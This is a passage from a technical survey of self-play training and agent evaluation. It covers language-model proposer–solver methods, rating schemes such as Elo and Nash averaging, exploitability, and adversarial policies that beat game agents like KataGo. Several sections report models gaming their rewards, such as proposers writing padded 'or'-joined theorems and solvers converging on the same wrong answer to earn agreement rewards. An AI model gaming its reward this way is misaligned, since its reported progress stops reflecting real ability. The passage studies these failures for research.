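*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the computer that checks the answers. It starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the label, the challenger earns $1 - 2|\hat p - \frac{1}{2}|$, which is highest when half of them match, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers matched the label.

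To find out whether the challenger needs training, Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from an untrained challenger. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Training the challenger accounted for two thirds of the gain in the smaller model but only about a third in the larger one. The rest came from practising on questions the starting model could already write.

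### How a proposer differs from an opponent

In hide-and-seek, the hider gains whatever the seeker loses, so its best result is a perfect shelter. A proposer rewarded the same way would set impossible problems, and the solver would learn nothing. Absolute Zero removes that incentive by giving the proposer no reward for tasks the solver never solves, although the two rewards do add up to 1 on tasks it sometimes gets right. In R-Zero, the challenger's reward rises as agreement among the solver's answers increases to 50%, then falls as agreement increases further.

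An equilibrium between proposer and solver doesn't offer the safety that it does in poker, because the two could settle into a stable routine of easy or useless problems. The important measure is whether the solver improves on problems from outside the training loop.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat the proposer and prover as cooperating agents. They model theorems as points in a network, where the proposer moves at random between neighbouring theorems. They prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and certain assumptions hold about what a trained prover can do. Their result supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that a language model's proposals explore mathematics this way.

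### Learning from random programs

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both start from models already trained on a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it.

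The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and they teach nothing. They chose a reward that asks whether a program's output would push the learner in a direction in which it has already been moving:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|.$$

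Here $\nabla L(y)$ is the gradient of the learner's error on output $y$, $\theta_{\text{now}}$ are its current parameters, and $\theta_{\text{half}}$ are its parameters from halfway through the run so far. $P$ rescales each parameter by the optimiser's current step size. Output that the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and noise should give a gradient in an unrelated direction, so both earn little reward. Because of the absolute value, a program that would undo recent learning earns as much as one that would extend it. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several others at small scale.

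With more computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it never trained on any of them. Its error followed a power law, falling towards a fixed floor. However, the researchers used error on text and DNA to choose training settings, so the process still relied on some natural data.

In the main control, the learner trained on random programs in the same language and improved much more slowly, so the generator's choices mattered. None of 164 million random programs produced Fibonacci numbers or powers of a number, while the trained generator found both within 512 rounds. Training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so these experiments don't show whether the method would help a model of useful size.

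### Competing with earlier answers

Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN, starts with a set of prompts and human answers. As Le, Tran and colleagues (2025) explain in *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models*, the model generates its own rejected answers, which reduces the need for people to label good and bad ones. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to a prompt that already has a human answer $y$. Training then produces a new model $\pi$ by increasing

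$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

The new model becomes more likely to give the human answer and less likely to give the old model's answer, and it then supplies the rejected answers for the next round. The gains stop once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, because the two sets no longer differ. Since this training makes the model copy its data more closely, the fair control is to fine-tune the starting model for longer on the same human answers. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than existing methods with a team-based version that also needs no further human supervision.

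Nash learning from human feedback replaces the human answers with a judge, usually a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The usual alternative is to train the model to maximise a single score given to each answer, but such scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

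If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, then most people will prefer another answer to whichever one the model settles on. If the training data compare all three pairs equally often, the answers get equal scores. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, A gets the highest score even though most people prefer C to A. The equilibrium is to choose each answer a third of the time, because no answer beats that mixture more than half the time.

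To look for this equilibrium, researchers train the model against an opposing policy, which can be the model itself. The reward for an answer is the probability that the judge prefers it to the opponent's answer. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, so a simple learner can cycle between strategies without settling. Nash learning adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, like the regularised updates that make the final policy converge in other games. But the equilibrium is only as good as the judge, and if the judge favours long answers, the model will learn to write them. A useful control would be to train one model with a separate score for each answer and another with the preference game, using the same comparisons, and then have new people judge their answers.

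### Why tasks need a checkable answer

R-Zero gives the highest reward to questions on which the solver's answers are split, and its labels are least reliable on those questions. The share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver's mathematics score fell by 2.6 points in the fourth round. The score of a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round.

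Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. By a second set of checks, the smallest model got worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on its own output may also make that output less varied. When one network played both roles, its performance peaked after the first round and its labels were less accurate, which they attribute to overconfidence in its own questions.

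In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the reward from the filter that decides which tasks enter training. The solver predicted program outputs and earned its reward either for being correct or for agreeing with its other answers. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output.

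| Language | Solver's reward | Before training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Correct answers | 14% | 71% | under 1% |
| Python | Agreement | 14% | 67% | under 1% |
| Artificial | Correct answers | 53% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Artificial | Agreement | 53% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Even a solver that never saw a correct answer improved when the filter was used. Without the filter, a Python solver failed even when its reward came from the program's real output, because the tasks filled up with programs whose results depended on chance or on details of how the computer displays numbers. A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers failed for a different reason, which is that it could get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. It failed sooner when the proposer's reward used correct outputs. Pu and colleagues think this proposer's cleaner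 tasks made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

The collapse may be partly due to the proposer's reward in this experiment, which was the solver's failure rate. Unlike the reward in Absolute Zero, it was highest for tasks that nobody could solve. The results show that a filter can be essential, but training without one might go less badly with a better reward.

Letting even a few failed programs through the filter also does damage before test scores fall. When 5% of failed programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems of the same kind collapsed only when 40% got through. A trainer who can run the programs should therefore track that gap as well as the test score.

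### Longer training runs

A proposer can exploit its reward even when proofs are checked perfectly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model, the solver, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each unsolved problem in a fixed set of 3,323 targets, a proposer wrote a related but easier theorem, and the solver attempted the target and the new theorem eight times each. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but they did little to help it with the targets.

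The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the guide, which scores each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. The table compares the full method with simpler versions.

| Version | Result on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the targets alone | Baseline |
| Proposer not shown the targets, no guide | No better than the baseline |
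| Proposer shown the targets but never trained | Better than the baseline, until the solver outgrew its theorems |
| Trained proposer, no guide | Better still, with a projected limit of 65.5% solved |
| Trained proposer and guide | Best, with a projected limit of 67.1% solved |

Showing the proposer the unsolved problems therefore mattered more than the guide did. The guide's 1.6-point advantage is only slightly larger than the 1.1% by which the projected limit varied when the researchers dropped half the data.

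After 6.3 million attempts, the seven-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each. The small model had trained on those same problems for about 200 rounds, and its total included every problem it solved at any point, so the comparison isn't evidence that it is better at proving theorems in general. Still, the run shows that self-play can keep producing gains for far longer than R-Zero's three rounds when a computer checks the proofs.

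The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. With one standard training method, the solver's answers to each problem became almost identical, so it solved the problem either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a different update rule, and they suggest that an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model could also work.

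Self-play with language models can also produce something like cycling. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's challenger increasingly reused questions from earlier rounds, because its repetition penalty compared questions only within the current batch. The challenger also repeated the same calculation with a different story, for instance replacing chickens and rabbits with cars and wheels. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program, compares it with programs from all earlier rounds and penalises close matches. The solver also trains on old questions, which make up 30% of its data, much as game-playing agents train against past checkpoints.

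With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. It had already reached 50.7 after three rounds, so the advantage came partly from better rounds and partly from being able to run more of them.

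## Measuring progress when no ranking is stable

Most of the numbers a training run produces don't show whether the agent is getting better. The win rate in plain self-play stays near 50% because both sides improve or decline together. Ratings put many policies on one scale, but a policy's rating depends on which other policies are in the pool as well as on how well it plays.

### How a copy changes the ratings

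Elo predicts each result from the difference between two ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proves that the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. The ratings therefore depend only on each player's total wins, not on which opponents they beat.

If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each wins one of its two matches. All three therefore get the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts an even result for every pair. Adding a second scissors agent changes the ratings, even though the original three agents play as before. Rock now wins two of its three matches and paper wins one, while each scissors agent wins one, loses one and draws one. If a draw counts as half a win, the ratings that fit these totals are +92 for rock, −92 for paper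 and 0 for scissors. Elo then gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, although rock always loses that match. With ten scissors agents, the predicted chance rises to 99%.

The same thing can happen in self-play if the pool contains many near-identical checkpoints from a period when the policy hardly changed. Any policy that beats those checkpoints gets a higher rating.

Elo also fails on real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo with their own multidimensional version, which gives each player a position in a disc game as well as a rating. They used the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with only its value network and the other with only its policy network.

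| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo predicted all three correctly, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies of an agent can still distort its ratings.

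### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues solve the problem of copies with Nash averaging. This method treats the table of log odds as a meta-game, finds the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, and rates each agent by its average result against that mixture. For rock, paper and scissors, the mixture gives each agent a third. When the second scissors agent joins, the two scissors agents get a sixth each. Rock still meets scissors and paper a third of the time each, so its rating stays at 0, as do the other ratings.

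The method covers only the agents in the table, so a strategy that nobody has included has no effect on the ratings. It also gives the same rating to every agent that has positive probability in the equilibrium. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first place with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the collection had too many games that suit programs. The tied ratings also don't help a trainer decide which of those agents to keep.

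The ratings can also change abruptly. In the earlier example with A, B and C, noise that reverses C's narrow win over A shifts all of the equilibrium's weight to A. If we use those scores instead of log odds, B's rating then drops from 0 to −0.6, although B didn't play in that match.

Ignoring copies is not always desirable either. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that when the method rates agents on a set of tasks, users cannot give important tasks more weight.

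### α-Rank and newer methods

α-Rank, one of the rules PSRO can use to weight its population, also serves as a ranking. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, order agents by the share of time an evolving population spends on each one. Occasionally one member switches to another agent at random. Members then copy one another, preferring those with higher scores, until the newcomer's agent either dies out or takes over. The parameter α sets how strong that preference is.

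Duplicate agents still affect this ranking. When α is large, a population of paper players switches to scissors twice as often if there are two scissors agents instead of one, so it spends less time on paper.

| Agent | Elo, before and after the copy | Nash average, before and after | α-Rank share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, +92 | 0, 0 | 33%, 40% |
| Paper | 0, −92 | 0, 0 | 33%, 20% |
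| Each scissors agent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 33%, 20% |

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends protection against copies to games with any number of players and any kind of score. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal picks everyone's policy and no player would gain by committing to one fixed policy instead. A policy's rating is the amount a player would gain by committing to it, which is never more than zero. Of all such equilibria, the method picks the one that makes the largest gain as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. One use is a chatbot leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts. Submitting many similar prompts that a model handles well could raise its Elo rating but would not change the deviation ratings.

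In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (September 2026), Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues replace the single ranking with a model that predicts a separate equilibrium for each prompt, task or group of users. The agents that an equilibrium gives positive probability form the set of winners for that case. A penalty on the mixture of agents makes it change smoothly as the scores change. However, Balduzzi and colleagues had noted that one smoothed equilibrium of this kind is no longer immune to added copies of an agent.

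### Two pools and two rankings

In 2026 Deng, Xu and colleagues published *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, a benchmark to test how much the choice of pool matters in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They built 54 agents of 18 types, including neural networks that predict the opponent's next move, simple statistical predictors and a player that moves at random. Every pair played matches of 500 rounds, and the researchers repeated the tournament with ten random seeds. They also ran a smaller tournament with 19 agents of the same 18 types.

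The two rankings had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. A recurrent neural network came first in the large pool, and a reinforcement learning agent came first in the small one. The recurrent networks earned most of their points by exploiting predictable opponents, so their rank depended on how many such opponents the pool contained.

Deng and colleagues also found 177 three-way cycles in the smaller tournament. Eighteen types form 816 possible trios, and about 204 of them would be cyclic if coin flips decided every match. The strength of the cycles is better evidence than their number. In the strongest cycle, every agent beat the next by at least 37 points per 500 rounds, but in the tenth strongest the narrowest win was only 16 points. The standard error for two agents that both play almost at random is about 6 points, so many of the weaker cycles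 could be noise.

α-Rank put the random player first in the smaller tournament, although it had only the seventh-highest score. Deng and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but uniform random play is the game's equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it.

### Tracking a training run

Since no single rating is reliable, a trainer needs several measurements. The simplest is a set of opponents that never changes and plays no part in training, so that any change in the results comes from the learner. These opponents should play in different ways. For a simulated football game, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied Nash averaging to ten teams from earlier training runs and kept the three with positive weight. One of the three was only fifth by Elo, so choosing the top three by rating would have left it out. It had won or drawn 59.7% of its games against the team that Elo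 ranked first. (That figure includes draws, so it doesn't prove that the lower-rated team was better.)

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed set of test opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks. The set can also favour one training method. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games with hidden information, used a test opponent trained with the ReBeL method, and ReBeL agents did well against it partly because of what they had learned by playing themselves. Test opponents should therefore come from more than one training method.

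The trainer should also play every checkpoint against every other, which can reveal forgetting and cycles that a fixed set of opponents may miss. The number of games grows roughly with the square of the number of checkpoints. At 400 games per pair, 20 checkpoints need 76,000 games and 100 need about 2 million. Playing fewer games per pair saves time but makes the results noisier. At 30 games per pair, which Hernandez and colleagues used, the standard error of the win rate in an even match is about nine percentage points.

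The checkpoints' weights in the equilibrium are also an unstable summary of the table, because they can change when new checkpoints are added. In Hernandez and colleagues' PSRO run, the 92nd checkpoint had the largest weight among the first 92, at about 3%. Adding the last eight checkpoints to the table reduced that weight to about 1%.

For each new policy, the trainer should report the worst result as well as the mean. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of ten language models play 20,000 hands of poker. Each pair played every sequence of deals twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. Grok 4 came third by average winnings, at 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its average came from large wins in a few pairings. GPT-5.2 came first and was the only model with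 a winning record against every opponent.

The worst result is usually too low, however, because it is the lowest of many noisy numbers. If a policy is exactly even with 100 opponents and plays each of them 100 times, its lowest win rate will be about 37% by chance alone. The trainer should replay the worst few pairings and report the new results.

Independent runs should play each other, because a run can look successful just by beating its own earlier checkpoints. Hernandez and colleagues put one run's checkpoints in the rows of a table and another's in the columns, then solve the table as a zero-sum game. A positive value for the game means that the best mixture from the first run beats the best mixture from the second. Repeating the calculation with only the first 10 checkpoints from each run, then the first 20 and so on, shows when one run pulled ahead and requires no extra matches.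 The method compares whole populations, so a trainer who plans to keep only the newest policy should also play it against the other run's late checkpoints.

### Exact exploitability

Unlike these tests, exploitability accounts for opponents that nobody has trained, because it uses the best response among all possible strategies in the game. To calculate it exactly, a program fixes one player's policy and works backwards from the end of the game to find the other player's best response. In each situation that the responding player can tell apart, the program weights the possible hidden cards by how likely they are under the fixed policy, then picks the action with the highest average score. The program has to cover the entire game tree, so the exact calculation is feasible only if the game is small enough.

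| Game | Approximate size | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 936 situations | 30 microseconds |
| Liar's Dice and versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | 6–27 million situations | Under 2 minutes |
| Two-player limit Texas Hold'em | $10^{14}$ decision points | Barely feasible |
| Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em | $10^{160}$ decision points | Out of reach |
| Go | $10^{170}$ decision points | Out of reach |

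The size and time for Liar's Dice and the hidden-move games come from Rudolph and colleagues, who wrote the software for their comparison of seven algorithms. The time for Leduc poker and the figures for Texas Hold'em and Go come from *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020).

Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability is not very informative for deterministic agents in games such as chess. A strong program that loses to a single line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two differ in how much training an attacker needs to find a winning line.

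Matches against a strong opponent can understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained a weak agent for Leduc poker and played it against a policy very close to equilibrium. That policy won 0.72 chips per game, only 30% of what a best response would have won, because it plays safely and doesn't adapt to the opponent's mistakes.

### Approximate best responses

In a large game, the trainer can freeze the agent and train an attacker against it instead. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines a neural network with look-ahead search, much as AlphaZero does. It can also use the frozen agent's policy to work out which hidden cards are likely, but it doesn't see the cards.

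Using an attacker to estimate exploitability takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. The experiments in large games used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day. The attacker's score is also only a lower bound on exploitability, so a low score can mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker is weak.

Timbers and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of no-limit Texas Hold'em, using bad players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared their attacker with local best response, an older method that needs no training, looks only one decision ahead and assumes that the opponent will call from then on.

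| Frozen player | Share of exploitability found by the trained attacker | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did well against the player that always calls because its assumption about that player was exactly right. Neither method was better in every case, so it makes sense to run several attackers and report the highest score, which is the tightest of the lower bounds.

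An attacker can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Those later versions were still far from perfect, since even the final agent with full search couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The attacker probably failed against them because it started from random weights, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the attacker's network to predict the results of the agent's self-play games. In Go, the attacker won, but by relying on how computers score a finished board.

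A trainer can check the attacker by running it against an agent with a known weakness, such as an early checkpoint. If the attacker misses that weakness, its low score against the final agent is little evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. The trainer should also report how the attacker's score changes with more training, because a score that is still rising underestimates the agent's exploitability.

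The test also has to use the agent exactly as it will play. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles, calculates a mixture of actions for each decision. Within the program's own model of the game, an opponent that knew this mixture gained only 0.0004 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the program always chose the most likely action instead, the opponent gained 0.117, nearly 300 times as much. *PokaiTrainer* also reports that another agent, which used a different search method, was competitive against fixed opponents but lost to a local best response however it chose its actions.

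## Finding weaknesses by training an adversary

Training an attacker against a frozen agent gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and the attacker's games can show what the weakness is. Researchers call the frozen agent the victim and the attacker the adversary.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the victim with the settings it will use in real play, including any look-ahead search.
2. Train the adversary in games against the victim alone, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. Because the victim no longer changes, an ordinary single-agent algorithm can do the training.
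3. Check that the wins are real.

The third step takes several tests. The games should use rules and scoring that the victim trained under. The victim should also play ordinary opponents and opponents that move at random, to show how often it loses without the adversary. The adversary should then play an opponent that the victim beats. If the adversary loses, it beat the victim by finding a specific weakness, not just by becoming the better player.

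### Simulated bodies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to attack the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty takers that Bansal and colleagues had trained against their own past versions. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner falls over without being touched. To test whether the blocker's posture caused the fall, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a typical starting position.

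| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker. But when it can't see the adversary, it wins 99% of games, so the adversary was winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. In the penalty game, though, these two controls won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so an adversary's wins there are weaker evidence of a specific attack.

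A sumo wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule so that a fall before any contact counted as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had scored it as a draw. This change gives the adversary more wins, but those falls were still mistakes because the victim's training had penalised draws as heavily as losses.

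### Modelling KataGo during search

These victims were not strong by human standards. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. KataGo's strength depends on the number of visits, or steps of look-ahead search, it makes before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search it plays like a weak professional, and that beyond 128 visits it plays better than any human. The estimate relies on chains of matches between programs, so it assumes that strength is transitive.

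In ordinary self-play, a program searches ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. An adversary that searched this way would not predict the victim's blunders. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that, on the victim's turns, it samples a move from KataGo's network. On the adversary's own turns, the search still weighs promising moves against unexplored ones. This method requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

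The model of the victim is exact if the victim doesn't search, but underestimates a victim that does. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits. The main results use the first version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early KataGo checkpoints and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. It could also learn from games it lost, because its network had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board.

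### The pass attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training computation, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passes as if it had already won, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Computer scoring treats every remaining stone as alive, so KataGo gets no points for areas that contain the adversary's stones.

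Two human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. The attack could therefore be said to exploit the scoring rather than the play. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, receives them as part of its input and was running without its optional settings for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134 points on average after its last move, though it was one move away from losing by 86. KataGo made a serious mistake under the rules it was using, but the mistake is weak evidence of how well it judges a fight.

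The attack was also fragile, winning about 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits and no longer working at 32. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against near-superhuman KataGo, but Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to real match play. They then patched KataGo to pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

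### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, sometimes over more than 100 moves.
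4. It fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. The attack tends to win or lose by a large margin. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, most of the attack's wins and all of its losses are by more than 100 points.

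The patch sometimes forced KataGo to play when passing was the only safe choice. Another adversary learned to exploit this flaw but lost to the unpatched program, so Wang and colleagues needed to test the ring attack on both versions.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
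| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

KataGo needs more than an hour per move to search ten million visits on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the standard error of the 72% figure is about six percentage points, so the last two rows don't show that the extra search helped, although the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. KataGo also used 1,024 parallel search threads at 10 million visits, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

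More search helps in some positions. The expert chose ten decisive positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, and 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. By the end of its training, the adversary had practised against KataGo using as many as 131,072 visits, and it had probably learned to set traps that take longer to close.

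This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier checkpoint, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Much of the adversary's training computation went into running KataGo's search, and the adversary needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had played.

The adversary remained a poor Go player. FAR AI's *Human games* shows Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beating it convincingly. Over more than 2,300 games on the public Go server KGS, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. In these games it modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have held it back.

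### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without training it further, against two other Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but both programs were probably playing above human level, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. A novice-level player would normally win none of these games.

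The expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

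Pelrine describes the method in PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* as "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn. He distracted the program with moves in other corners while completing the encirclement. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that the program Fine Art has a similar weakness. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, so it does not depend on one set of network weights or a memorised sequence of moves.

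### Is KataGo superhuman?

These results started an argument about what to call such programs. One blog post is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, said his team had started to use the term "typically superhuman".

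A program can misjudge nearly all of the dangerous positions and still have an excellent rating, because those positions are so rare in normal play. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons.

The attack can also be seen as ordinary preparation for an opponent. A chess player who uses a computer to find the flaw in a rival's favourite opening gets credit for the win, and Pelrine likewise had to learn a general plan and adapt it to each game. But the adversary had practised for about a million games against copies of its victim, which no chess player can do with a human rival. KataGo's frozen network also couldn't learn from a loss, while a human champion would be unlikely to fall for the same plan 14 times. It would also be very surprising if any amount of preparation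 let a novice regularly beat a champion.

Average strength is the relevant standard for a practice partner, but not for a program that someone has to rely on against a determined opponent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), which tests defences, sets two goals for such a program. It should not make mistakes that humans can easily correct, and an adversary trained with little computation should not beat it reliably. The KataGo version that Wang and colleagues attacked clearly missed the first goal. Whether it also missed the second depends on whether the computation used to train the ring attack, 14% of KataGo's, counts as little.

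### Public play and automated search

A trainer can also let the public look for weaknesses. Five days after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone compete against it for four days to see whether unusual play could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing their characters. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

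The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. Such a team may have found a repeatable trick or may just have been strong. The average team played only about two games, which left little time to study the opponent. Even so, a weakness can go unnoticed through years of public play. KataGo had been available since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did.

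Instead of training an adversary, a program can search for starting positions in which the agent plays badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this with a method they call MADRID. They tested TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, to control a team in simulated eleven-a-side football. A scenario specifies where the ball and 20 of the players start, and play lasts for 128 steps or until someone scores. Using $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average score of the first team, the method estimates TiZero's regret as

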